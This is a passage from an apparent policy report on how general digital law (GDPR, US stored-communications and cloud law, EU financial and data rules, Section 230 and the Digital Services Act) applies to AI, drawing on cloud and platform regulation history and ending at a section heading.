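It is harder to decide whether a trained model itself contains personal data. A model is a large set of numbers, and nobody can look up a person in it as they would in a database. Hamburg's data protection commissioner therefore argued in July 2024 that large language models do not store personal data at all. But models memorise some of their training text. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues extracted 604 memorised passages from OpenAI's GPT-2, some containing people's names and contact details.

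The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, addressed AI models in Opinion 28/2024, at Ireland's request. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of someone extracting that data from it, or obtaining it through queries, is insignificant, given the means reasonably likely to be used. Regulators must judge this case by case. Developers can rely on their "legitimate interests" instead of consent, but only if the training is necessary for those interests and the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh them. If a developer trained a model unlawfully, a regulator can order the developer to fix the problem, retrain the model or, in serious cases, delete it. A model that becomes anonymous falls outside the GDPR from then on, even if the training was unlawful.

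That came about two years after ChatGPT, which is fast for this field. It also left companies with a test but few answers, which is the drawback Koops describes in abstract rules.

False output is a further problem because the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and gives people a right to correction. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher, complained to Poland's regulator in 2023 about details of his life that ChatGPT had invented. The privacy group noyb complained in Austria in 2024 after ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth, and in Norway in 2025 on behalf of a man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the killer of two of his children. Unlike Mark Walters in his US defamation case, these complainants do not have to prove that OpenAI was careless or that they lost anything. But in the Austrian case, OpenAI said it could block an output but not correct it.

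Erasing a person's data from a model is just as difficult. The reliable method is to retrain the model without the data, which is far too expensive to repeat for each request. Researchers have developed cheaper "unlearning" methods, but *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that these often hide information instead of removing it. Models retained an average of 21% of the text they were meant to forget, and 83% after the researchers compressed them, a routine step that makes models cheaper to run. The right to erasure is not worded for any particular technology, but it assumes that data is stored as records that can be deleted.

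### Harms that involve no personal data

Data protection law was already in force, so it reached several AI harms first: training on people's posts without a legal basis, leaked conversations, unexplained refusals, false claims about real people, and chatbots that children could use freely. It can also help where discrimination law cannot. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) warned in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* that AI may sort people into new groups that match no protected characteristic. The GDPR still applies in such cases because it covers any decision about an identifiable person.

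The GDPR applies only to the processing of personal data. A model can help someone design a pathogen or find a flaw in a power station's software without processing any. OpenAI could have met every demand the Garante made in 2023 with a far more dangerous model. The GDPR does not protect companies either, so a chatbot that falsely accuses a business of fraud does not breach it unless it also names a person.

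Zuiderveen Borgesius thought AI would probably need additional rules, but he advised writing them for each sector because AI's uses were too varied for general regulation. That was sound advice in 2018, when most systems did one task, but it does not fit general-purpose models.

### What the GDPR cost

A technology-neutral law can still do economic harm. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in the Google Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared after the GDPR took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half. Using a model of how consumers choose apps, the researchers estimated that the law would reduce consumers' benefit from apps by about a third in the long run.

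The loss may be smaller than these findings suggest. The GDPR applied to every app in the store at once, leaving no obvious group of unaffected apps for comparison. Google was also removing bad apps, and said it had taken down more than 700,000 in 2017 alone. The estimate of consumers' benefit leaves out any gain from better privacy, which was the purpose of the law. The fall in new apps is the more worrying finding, because nobody can know which of the missing apps would have been popular.

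Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared European start-ups with American ones before and after GDPR took effect in May 2018. European firms had 17.6% fewer deals a week than the comparison predicted, and raised 39.6% less per deal on average. American investment boomed in 2018 for unrelated reasons, which could account for some of the gap, and investors may have held back only until the rules became clearer.

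The GDPR may also have helped the large companies that many people hoped it would restrain. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) examines more than 27,000 websites. In the week after the law took effect, sites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% but tended to keep the biggest, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, though it lasted in advertising. Dickinson's warning about established firms therefore applies to general law too. Some of these problems arise because the GDPR is so broad, applying to a one-person app maker as well as to Google. A rule that covered only frontier developers would not apply to the app maker.

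### The pending amendments

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the GDPR and the cookie rules as part of its Digital Omnibus, the package that also delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties. Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026) puts the promised saving from the whole package at €5 billion by 2029. The AI Act changes passed in July 2026, but the GDPR changes are still under negotiation.

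The Commission wanted information to stop counting as personal data for a company that could not reasonably identify the person, even if another company could. It also wanted the GDPR to state that developing and running AI can be a legitimate interest, and to let developers keep small amounts of sensitive data that end up in training sets despite their efforts to exclude it. For cookies, it proposed letting users refuse with one click, making sites wait six months before asking again, and letting users set their browser to answer automatically. The Commission had tried earlier to replace the ePrivacy Directive, but gave up in 2025 after eight years.

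EU governments agreed their position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, they want to keep the current definition of personal data, add standards for data in which codes replace names, and make AI training easier. Rudl (2026) writes in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the position weakens privacy and opens personal data to AI training, while Sweden's main business federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, complains that governments are retreating from simplification. Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS.

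The proposed clause on AI training would put an AI-specific rule inside the GDPR, Europe's best-known technology-neutral law. It would mostly confirm what is already in Opinion 28/2024, but it would bind courts. Developers who want certainty have reason to like the clause, but lawmakers will have to amend the law again if training methods change. Berjon, in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, thinks that only a few of the Commission's data provisions really simplify the law and that many more would work against the Commission's own aims.

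## What does the history of cloud computing show?

Cloud computing means renting storage, processing power or software from a provider over a network, on demand, instead of buying and running one's own machines. Services range from a bare virtual computer to a finished product such as web-based e-mail. Many developers of large AI models train and run them on machines rented this way.

Amazon began renting out servers in 2006, and by 2010 many people thought the business needed a law of its own. A company's files might be stored in a country it had never dealt with, where the police could ask for them. If the files leaked, the customer and the provider could each blame the other. A handful of firms, mostly American, seemed likely to hold everyone's data. In January 2010 Microsoft's chief lawyer, Brad Smith, asked Congress for a "Cloud Computing Advancement Act", with stronger privacy for stored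 data and heavier penalties for hacking data centres. Congress never passed one, but the United States already had an increasingly outdated statute covering data kept on other people's computers.

### Two kinds of service

Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986 to fill a gap in general law. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution usually requires police to get a warrant before they search a home. *A User's Guide to the Stored Communications Act* (Kerr, 2004) gives three reasons why it might not protect e-mail on a provider's computer. The Supreme Court had held that people lose protection for information they reveal to a third party. Investigators could demand records from a company with a subpoena, which doesn't require probable cause. And a private company could search its own machines and pass on whatever it found.

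The Act's drafters decided which companies it should cover by looking at how people used networks in 1986. People sent messages, which a provider stored until the recipient collected them, and the Act calls this an "electronic communication service". Because computing was expensive, businesses such as hospitals and banks also sent data away for storage or processing, which the Act calls a "remote computing service". Police needed a warrant for a message that had been waiting for 180 days or less. For older messages, and for files held by a remote computing service, they needed only a subpoena if they notified the customer, and they could sometimes delay the notice.

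Kerr follows a single e-mail through these rules. While it sits unopened at a commercial provider, police need a warrant. Once the recipient has opened it and left it on the server, the provider is merely storing it, and police need only a subpoena. If the recipient's account is with a university, the Act does not cover the opened message at all, because it covers storage services only if they are open to the public. In 2004 a federal appeals court in the western states held instead that opening a message makes no difference, so the protection of an e-mail then depended partly on where in the country the case arose.

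The 180-day rule made some sense when storage was scarce. Storing a gigabyte cost about $85,000 in 1984 and five cents in 2011, according to Kerr's *The Next Generation Communications Privacy Act*. *Impractical and Unconstitutional* (McCutcheon, 2024) traces the rule to the idea of abandoned property, since someone who leaves mail at the post office for a year probably doesn't want it, but by 2011 people kept everything. The law still treated live interception as the main threat to privacy, although investigators now relied more on stored data. In 2012 they obtained only three federal wiretap orders specifically for electronic communications, while Google alone received 1,896 search warrants from American investigators in the last six months of that year.

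Search engines did not exist in 1986, and Kerr thinks that search queries probably fall outside both categories, although Google has argued that the Act covers them. It is also unclear whether the Act covers conversations with chatbots. Under the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, the rules for remote computing do not cover files whose contents the provider may use for anything besides storage and processing. Conversations that a company uses to train its models may therefore fall outside those rules.

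### The Constitution repairs the statute

Prosecutors accused Steven Warshak, who ran a herbal supplement company, of fraud. They made his internet provider hand over some 27,000 e-mails without a warrant, according to EPIC's *Federal Appeals Court Finds A "Reasonable Expectation of Privacy" in Email* (2010). In December 2010, in *United States v. Warshak*, an appeals court held that this violated the Fourth Amendment, and that the Stored Communications Act was unconstitutional to the extent that it allowed such warrantless access. No federal appeals court had answered the question before, according to Welty's *Big News about Law Enforcement Access to Email*.

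The ruling did little for Warshak himself. Prosecutors could still use the e-mails because the agents had relied on the Act in good faith. Without the outdated statute, investigators would not have had that excuse.

Large providers then began to insist on warrants nationwide. McCutcheon notes that the Justice Department admits the 180-day rule has no principled basis. In April 2016 the House of Representatives voted 419 to 0 for a bill to require warrants, but the Senate never passed it, and the 180-day rule is still in the U.S. Code.

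This is good evidence for technology-neutral rules, since a constitutional amendment from 1791 had to correct a statute from 1986. But the correction took 24 years. In the meantime, the Act was the most reliable protection for stored e-mail, and Kerr judged in 2004 that it worked reasonably well. He later proposed a single warrant requirement for the contents of anything a provider holds for a customer. That would still be a special rule for communications, but without the categories that went out of date.

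### Data in Dublin

The Act's drafters also assumed that users and their data would be in the United States. In 2013 federal agents investigating drug trafficking obtained a warrant for a customer's e-mail, and Microsoft found that the messages were in its Dublin data centre. According to Justia's *United States v. Microsoft Corp* (2018), Microsoft refused to produce them and a court held it in contempt. An appeals court reversed, holding that the Act did not apply abroad. On that reading, a provider could put e-mail beyond the reach of an American warrant by moving it to a server abroad, even if the customer had never left the United States.

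In March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court, Congress settled the point by passing the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act. A provider subject to US law must now produce the data it controls, wherever it stores them. The Supreme Court then dismissed the case as moot. Because the rule depends on the company's control of the data, it will still apply if providers change how they spread files among their servers.

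The foreign side of the problem has been harder. The CLOUD Act lets the US government make agreements under which another country's police can ask American providers for data directly. If the customer is a foreigner living abroad, the Act also lets a provider ask a US court to cancel an order that would break the law of a country with such an agreement. Only two agreements are in force, with Britain since 2022 and Australia since 2024. Lawfare, a website on national security law, reported in 2026 that talks with Canada and the EU had stalled. *Sovereignty without borders* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, says that events that year froze the EU talks.

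Microsoft therefore could not use the new procedure for an Irish customer today, and would have to rely on older principles about respecting foreign law. The GDPR also restricts handing personal data to foreign authorities without an international agreement. In June 2025 Microsoft told the French Senate that it could not guarantee that American authorities would not obtain French data. Balsillie Papers' *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* (2026) concludes that no American provider can guarantee this to Canadians either, whatever its contracts say. Better drafting would not resolve this conflict over whose law prevails.

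### How far general rules went

Existing law covered most other disputes about the cloud. In July 2012 the EU's data protection regulators explained how the 1995 directive applied to cloud computing. They said that the customer was normally the controller and the provider the processor, and that a small customer could not excuse an unlawful contract by saying a large provider had refused to negotiate. The Commission's cloud strategy that September proposed standards and model contract terms, but no general cloud statute.

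Cloud providers usually promise to secure their buildings, machines and basic software, and leave customers to secure what they put there. A 2019 breach at Capital One, an American bank, tested this division of responsibility. A former Amazon employee exploited a badly configured firewall on the bank's rented servers and copied the data of about 106 million people. The legal response did not require a law specific to cloud computing. The bank's regulator fined it $80 million, and the bank later agreed to pay $190 million to settle its customers' claims. A jury convicted the hacker under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the same law under which office workers had risked prosecution for checking social media.

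Banking supervisors had long held that a bank remains responsible for work it hands to a supplier. A 1962 US law already let them examine companies that do work for banks, and in 2019 Federal Reserve examiners inspected an Amazon data centre in Virginia. The European Banking Authority did write separate recommendations for cloud outsourcing, including on the right to inspect a provider and plans for leaving it. They applied from July 2018, and in September 2019 the authority replaced them with guidelines for all outsourcing. The cloud rules had been useful, and most of them turned out to suit other suppliers too.

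Technical standards followed a similar pattern. ISO/IEC 27001, the main international standard for information security, applies to any organisation, and the standards bodies added cloud supplements in 2014 and 2015.

The US government used its buying power to influence cloud security. Federal agencies already had to meet general security rules, but each agency checked each supplier for itself. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which began in December 2011, lets agencies share one assessment of a cloud service. An independent assessor tests the service against security controls drawn from the government's general catalogue. The middle of the three levels has more than 300 controls, on matters such as how staff log in and how quickly the provider repairs known flaws. FedRAMP applies only to cloud services, but its requirements are mostly general.

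FedRAMP also began without a statute, and Congress wrote it into law only in December 2022. Its weakness is that approval is slow. Approval could take a year or more and cost a small company a great deal, and the programme approved only a few hundred services in its first decade. It directly protects only government, though some private customers treat approval as a sign of quality.

### What general rules missed

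General rules mostly bind one company at a time, and they handled dependence on a few suppliers poorly. Each bank can write a sensible plan for the failure of its cloud provider, but it can't see that its rivals have all chosen the same provider and the same backup. On 20 October 2025, a fault in one Amazon region in Virginia disrupted services around the world, including British banks and the UK tax authority's website.

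The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, sets rules for banks and insurers and lets the EU's financial supervisors name the technology suppliers that the sector would find hardest to do without. In November 2025 they named 19, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The supervisors can inspect these companies, recommend changes and penalise those that refuse to cooperate. The recommendations are not binding on the suppliers, but as a last resort national authorities can order banks to stop using a supplier that ignores them. Britain gave its regulators similar powers in 2023.

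Cloud computing was a major reason for DORA, but the law covers information and communication technology services in general. Suppliers come under oversight based on how heavily the financial sector depends on them. The authorities could therefore bring a company that supplies AI models to banks under oversight without changing the law.

The EU's Data Act is closer to a true cloud law. It regulates cloud computing under the neutral-sounding name "data processing services", which it defines as services that give on-demand network access to a shared pool of computing resources. Since September 2025, customers have had the right to switch providers with no more than two months' notice, and normally to complete the move within 30 days after that. From January 2027, providers may not charge for switching.

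A 2018 EU regulation had only encouraged the cloud industry to write its own codes of conduct on switching providers, and the Commission later judged that these had achieved little. By March 2024, when the Data Act was in force but its switching rules did not yet apply, Google, Amazon and Microsoft had all dropped their fees for customers who took their data elsewhere. Britain's competition authority was investigating the same fees, so the Act may not have been the only reason.

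| Problem | Rule | What switches it on | Years after Amazon's 2006 launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security of US government data | FedRAMP | An agency's use of a cloud service | 5 |
| Data stored abroad | CLOUD Act | A provider's control of the data | 12 |
| Banks' shared dependence on suppliers | DORA | A supplier's importance to finance | 19 |
| Difficulty of leaving a provider | Data Act | Supply of a cloud service | 19 |

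These delays overstate the regulatory lag, because banks did not depend heavily on the cloud in 2006, but they are still long. Writing rules specifically for the cloud doesn't guarantee speed either. The EU's cybersecurity agency published a draft certification scheme for cloud services in December 2020. France wanted the highest certification level to require protection from foreign law, the Netherlands and others feared this would shut out American providers, and the scheme stalled for years. By the time a 2024 draft dropped the requirement, the dispute had become about trade and security policy.

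### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The Commission addressed foreign control of cloud services again on 3 June 2026, when it proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act. Wilson Sonsini's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes two main aims, which are to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and to help public bodies judge whether a cloud service is safe enough from foreign control, using criteria that the Act would set. European providers' share of the market fell from 26% in 2017 to 10% in 2020, according to Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act*.

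The proposal is not yet law, according to the European Parliament's briefing of 18 November, *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). The briefing reports that several EU organisations support the proposal, while other organisations, mostly from outside the EU, call it discriminatory. A week earlier, Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that members of the Parliament were pushing to reduce dependence on foreign providers.

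Warso and Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, doubt that the proposed Act will achieve this. It sets four levels of assurance for cloud services that public bodies buy, but it treats dependence on foreign companies as an information-security risk, and even a very secure service can leave its customers without an alternative. Warso and Irion expect the result to preserve the status quo.

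Despite its name, the proposal is a different kind of law from the AI Act. It deals with computing capacity, public purchasing and who controls the supplier. Its supporters would have much the same concerns if the rented computers ran only payroll software.

### Renting a model

Many businesses use AI as a cloud service. The recruitment tool may run on a supplier's servers and use a model on another company's, and the employer never has a copy of either. Much of the law on cloud suppliers therefore already covers AI suppliers. The employer needs a data-processing contract, a bank has to plan for losing access to the model, and since August 2025 FedRAMP has given priority to AI services that federal workers could use. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell both computing power and access to models, so the concern about dependence applies to AI too.

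The comparison between cloud computing and AI is weaker when it comes to switching providers. A customer who copies files from one storage service to another can expect the files to stay the same, but an employer that moves its recruitment tool to a different model may find that the tool ranks the same applicants differently, even if every record arrives intact.

The larger difference is in what can go wrong. A cloud fault is usually an outage or a breach, which mainly harms customers and the people whose data they hold. An AI model can do harm while working exactly as its user intends. A criminal who rents a server still has to know how to attack a hospital, but a capable model may supply some of that knowledge.

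Cloud providers sometimes discover unexpected problems in their systems. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, design flaws in ordinary processors that had gone unnoticed for years and could let one customer's program read another's data. But these flaws were a new way to cause a familiar problem, a data breach, and providers could reduce the danger by updating their software. Cloud services gain new functions because engineers add them. A provider does not usually discover after launch that its storage service can also find flaws in other people's software, but developers of general-purpose models have made roughly that kind of discovery.

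That limits how far AI rules can copy a scheme like FedRAMP. An assessor can work through 300 controls because security experts largely agree on what a well-run data centre looks like, and the same list can be used for the next one. This approach would also work for the servers that run a model and for the protection of its weights. But to assess the model's abilities, the assessor would need a list that includes abilities the developer may not have found yet.

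## What does the history of platform regulation show?

Cloud providers mostly store what their customers give them. Platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and TikTok also store what people post, but they decide which posts other people see. Lawmakers wrote the first general rules for online services before these platforms existed, and have argued ever since about whether the rules suit them.

### Two liability shields

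The American rule began as a fix to libel law. In 1991 a federal court in New York treated CompuServe, an online service that did not check its forums, like a bookshop, which is not liable for a libel it has no reason to know about. In 1995 a New York state court held that a rival service, Prodigy, could be liable for an anonymous post accusing the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud. The court considered Prodigy a publisher because it removed offensive messages. Companies that moderated their forums therefore faced more legal risk than those that did not.

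Congress reversed this result in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Courts may not treat an online service as the publisher of information that "another information content provider" supplied, and the service can remove objectionable material without losing this protection. A content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so a company is still liable for what it writes itself. In 1997 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected AOL even though Kenneth Zeran had told the company about fake advertisements that gave his phone number.

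The EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000 gave weaker protection. It covered transmitting data, caching it (making temporary copies to speed up delivery) and hosting it. A host lost this protection if it knew about illegal content and did not remove it promptly. Governments could not require companies to monitor everything their users posted.

Both laws are fairly technology-neutral, and they worked for services that nobody had imagined, such as Wikipedia and YouTube. But like the data protection directive of 1995, they were written around a particular business model, in their case carrying other people's content with little involvement in it.

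### When the company chooses

Ranking and recommendation made that assumption doubtful. In 2011, the EU Court of Justice held in L'Oréal v eBay that a host that helps sellers promote their offers is no longer neutral and can lose the shield. Ten years later, the Court held that YouTube does not lose the shield merely because its software recommends videos to suit each user. The shield depends on what the company knows, and automatic ranking does not mean that anyone at the company knows about a particular video.

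American courts have disagreed about whether Section 230 protects a platform's recommendations. In 2019 an appeals court held that it protected Facebook, whose software had allegedly recommended Hamas's posts to people likely to be interested in them. The Supreme Court took up the question in 2023, in a case about Islamic State videos on YouTube, but decided the case without answering it. In August 2024 another appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations are the company's own expression. Section 230 therefore did not block a suit by the mother of a ten-year-old girl who died copying a "blackout challenge" video that TikTok had recommended.

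Liability shields still have strong defenders, because companies that fear liability tend to remove lawful material too. Congress has substantively narrowed Section 230 only once, in 2018, to deal with sex trafficking. Within days, the classified-ads site Craigslist closed its personals section. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2021 that prosecutors had used the new offence only once.

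### Rules for platforms as such

The EU kept its limits on online platforms' liability and added new duties. The Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in October 2022, sets these duties according to what a service does and how many people it reaches.

| Type of service | Example | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any intermediary | An internet provider | Publish clear terms |
| Hosting service | A web host | Let anyone report illegal content, and explain removals |
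| Online platform, unless the company is small | A national marketplace | Handle complaints, explain recommendations, show minors no ads based on profiling |
| Platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly EU users | Facebook, Google Search | Assess and reduce systemic risks, pay for a yearly audit, give researchers data, keep a public archive of ads |

The threshold of 45 million users is about a tenth of the EU's population. "Systemic risks" include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, minors and users' mental health. Companies above the threshold must assess these risks every year, and also before they launch a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks.

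The duty to assess a feature before launch has worked at least once. In April 2024 TikTok introduced an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos. The Commission opened a case because TikTok had not first assessed the risk of addiction. TikTok suspended the rewards within days, and 105 days after the case opened the Commission made TikTok's promise to withdraw them from the EU binding.

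The Digital Markets Act, also from 2022, deals with the market power of the largest companies, which it calls gatekeepers. It applies to a fixed list of ten kinds of service, including search engines, social networks, web browsers and cloud computing. Generative AI is not on the list, and adding it would take new legislation. But a chatbot may still count as a "virtual assistant", which is on the list and is defined broadly enough to cover software that answers written requests and gives access to other services. According to Search Engine Journal, a July 2026 decision also means that chatbots with search functions can qualify for access to Google's search data. The fixed list has therefore been more flexible than it looks, though so far it has given chatbot companies a benefit and no duties.

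### ChatGPT as a search engine

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) came into force on 16 November 2022, two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its drafters had no such product in mind, so ChatGPT is a good test of whether definitions based on what a service does can cover something new.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | OpenAI adds web search to ChatGPT |
| April 2025 | OpenAI reports 41.3 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT search |
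| October 2025 | OpenAI reports 120.4 million |
| 31 August 2026 | The Commission designates ChatGPT a very large online search engine, on a figure of 159.1 million |
| January 2027 | The extra duties begin to apply |

The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine under the Digital Services Act, alongside Google Search and Microsoft's Bing, previously the only two designated search engines. It gave OpenAI four months from notification, "by January 2027", to comply (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*).

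*ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, a summary by the law firm Pinsent Masons, gives the definition the Commission had to apply. Under that definition, a search engine is an intermediary service that lets users enter a query on any subject, in any form, to search "in principle, all websites", or all websites in one language, and "returns results in any format" in which users can find related information.

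The words "any format" were the most useful to the Commission, because a paragraph of prose can be a search result just as a list of links can. The words "in principle" allow for gaps in coverage. Some publishers block ChatGPT's search tool, but Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) point out in *Between search and platform* that Google also indexes only about 400 billion documents out of trillions of pages. They work at The Future Society, a think tank, and argued for designation before it happened. Some of the best evidence that general law covers chatbots comes from the AI Act. Its preamble, which Lorente and Gardhouse also cite, allows a chatbot that searches the web to count as a search engine under the DSA.

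The "intermediary" requirement is harder to meet, because an intermediary handles other people's information and a chatbot writes its own answers. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker and colleagues argued in 2023 that large generative models are not hosting services, since users request the text but do not provide it. Lorente and Gardhouse reply that users do provide their prompts, which ChatGPT stores, and that some users also build and publish custom versions of ChatGPT. This argument is a little strained, because it treats ChatGPT as a host based on the prompts, while the main danger lies in the answers. But ordinary search engines do not fit the DSA's list of intermediaries well either, and nobody doubts that lawmakers meant to include Google.

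The European Commission's published reasoning is very short. Its fuller press release, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, describes ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it responds to queries, "including by searching the web".

Whether a chatbot is part of a larger platform also affects how the DSA applies to it. A Commission source told Agence Europe early in 2026 that the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is part of X. The Commission can investigate Grok as a feature of X, and opened a case on it in January 2026. The DSA thus covers similar technology in two different ways, and may not cover a chatbot that neither searches the web nor belongs to a platform.

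### Search is covered, but is chat?

The figure of 159.1 million counts only people who use ChatGPT's search function. Many conversations involve no search, and it is unclear how the DSA treats them. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the decision does not seem to separate ChatGPT's functions. They compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging. The Commission designated WhatsApp a very large platform in January 2026 only because of Channels, its tool for broadcasting to followers.

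Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest another way the rules could cover the chat function. OpenAI must assess risks from the designated service and its "related systems", which may include the chat function. The Commission has claimed the power to investigate related systems "where applicable", which leaves open whether the chat function is one of them.

Lorente and Gardhouse would go further and treat ChatGPT as a search engine even when it does not search. They argue that a model stores knowledge from much of the web in its parameters, and that drawing on this knowledge has the same purpose as consulting an index. The argument is sensible as policy, but it stretches the legal text a long way, because a model that answers from its parameters is not searching websites.

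Their suggestion that the Commission count all of ChatGPT's users has better support. The DSA counts people who have seen information that a search engine "indexed and presented", but ChatGPT decides when to search, so users may not know whether an answer came from a search. The online retailer Zalando raised a similar problem when it challenged its own designation under the DSA. In September 2025, the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission could count all 83 million of Zalando's users because the company could not tell which of them had seen other sellers' goods.

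Scope matters more than counting, though. The lawsuits over teenagers who died after using chatbots concern long private conversations, which may involve no web search. Minors and mental health are both on the Digital Services Act's list of systemic risks, yet OpenAI's duty to assess those risks in ordinary chat depends on how closely chat is connected to a search function, a test lawmakers chose for a different product.

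Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 had a similar gap. In November 2024 Ofcom, the regulator, explained that the Act covered chatbots that search more than one website or let users share content with one another. Private conversations with chatbots that did neither were mostly outside the Act.

### Enforcement so far

The Commission gains power over a company by designating it, but imposing a penalty takes much longer. It issued its first three fines between December 2025 and July 2026.

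| Company | What the Commission found | Fine | Time from opening the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Misleading "verified" ticks, a poor ad archive, obstacles for researchers | €120 million | 24 months |
| Temu | An inadequate assessment of the risk from illegal products | €200 million | 19 months |
| AliExpress | Poor assessment and control of the same risk | €550 million | 28 months |

The fine on X was the first decision against any company under the DSA (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). The DSA sets no deadline for finishing a case, according to PPC Land (2026), an advertising trade publication. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover.

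The Commission has read companies' risk assessments quite critically. Temu's assessment relied on general information about online shopping and did not examine whether Temu's own recommendations promoted illegal products. The Commission has provisionally called Meta's assessment of the risk from children under 13 using Facebook and Instagram "incomplete and arbitrary". Sarah K (2026) reports both cases for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, and concludes that the assessments are becoming a real tool of accountability.

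On 3 December 2026 the Commission provisionally found that Meta had done too little about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, some of which used AI-generated content to impersonate public figures. According to Xinhua's *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta's yearly reports had identified the risk, but it stayed largely unchanged through the first four. Meta can still contest the finding. If the finding is right, a company can report a serious risk and pay for an audit every year, yet leave the risk much as it was. But the reports also made it easier for the Commission to show that the problem had persisted, which a court hearing one victim's claim would have struggled to do.

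Outside scrutiny has been slower to develop. Independent researchers could not apply for companies' internal data until the end of October 2025, more than a year and a half after the DSA began to apply in full. PPC Land reports that Germany's coordinator had received eight applications by the end of that year, and that six of the applicants withdrew. Two months is too short to judge the scheme, but it has started poorly.

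Complying with the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is expensive. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) cites estimates for a single large platform that range from $150 million, from the research arm of a technology trade association, to €260 million a year, from the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. Unlike the GDPR, the DSA puts these costs only on companies with a very large audience. The article also raises concerns about the Commission's dual role as both a political body and the enforcer of the DSA against American companies, while the US government treats that enforcement as discriminatory.

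### Does Section 230 protect a chatbot?

The United States has not passed anything like the EU's Digital Services Act, so its dispute is still about whether Section 230 shields companies from liability. For chatbots, that depends on whether their words are information from "another" content provider or the company's own.

The argument against Section 230 protection for chatbots is that a chatbot composes its sentences, so the company that built it is responsible at least "in part" for creating them. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested this when the Supreme Court heard the YouTube case in February 2023, saying that an AI that writes poetry or polemics goes beyond selecting or digesting what others have written. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have also said that it should not cover generative AI.

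Courts have protected software that rearranges other people's words. In 2016 an appeals court sided with Google after its automatic excerpt from a web page ran two unrelated court cases together, so that a man's name appeared next to a crime against a child. A chatbot that summarises a web page does something similar, but can change the wording more. Defenders of chatbots add that every answer derives from text other people wrote and a prompt the user typed. But that argument would also protect human authors, who learn from other people's writing and answer other people's questions.

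Courts may decide that Section 230 protects a company when its chatbot quotes a web page accurately but not when the chatbot invents an accusation. OpenAI listed the law among its defences when it answered the Raine family's suit in November 2025. The rulings in the Walters and Character.AI cases did not depend on it, and by the end of 2025 no federal appeals court had decided whether it covers chatbot output.

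In June 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill to exclude generative AI from Section 230. Senator Ted Cruz blocked an attempt to pass it that December. The bill would have added an AI-specific exception to a technology-neutral statute, much as the EU's proposed clause on AI training would add one to the GDPR.

### How well the definitions stretched

On an optimistic reading, definitions based on function worked. EU lawmakers did not have to amend the DSA to cover ChatGPT, and the AI summaries in Google Search did not need a new designation because Google Search was already designated. As early as March 2024, the Commission was asking Google, Microsoft and other companies how they managed the risks of generative AI. The law firm Slaughter and May concludes from ChatGPT's designation that a service's reach and risk now matter more than its label.

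The pessimistic reading is that the definitions were extended late and only in part. AI Act duties for OpenAI's models began in August 2025, a year before the designation. The Commission took ten months to act on a user figure well over twice the threshold, although Vermeulen and Lemoine had already set out ways to designate ChatGPT in 2023.

The delay is weak evidence against neutral drafting, because ChatGPT's search function had fewer than 45 million reported users until 2025, and an AI statute with a user threshold and a formal decision could have been just as slow. The partial coverage is better evidence because it comes from the definition itself. A rule about search engines can be read broadly, but it will always fit a chatbot best where the chatbot works like a search engine.

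The threshold of 45 million users is also a poor fit for advanced AI, because a model with only a few thousand customers could help one of them do enormous harm. Audience size is a sensible measure for a feed or a search engine, which can do a little harm to each of many people.

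## What happens when an AI law is added to general digital law?

Duties under the EU's AI Act depend on what a system is for or, for general-purpose models, on what the model can do, not on the size of the audience. The Act applies on top of the EU's other digital laws, so companies have to comply with all of them.

### How the Act is built

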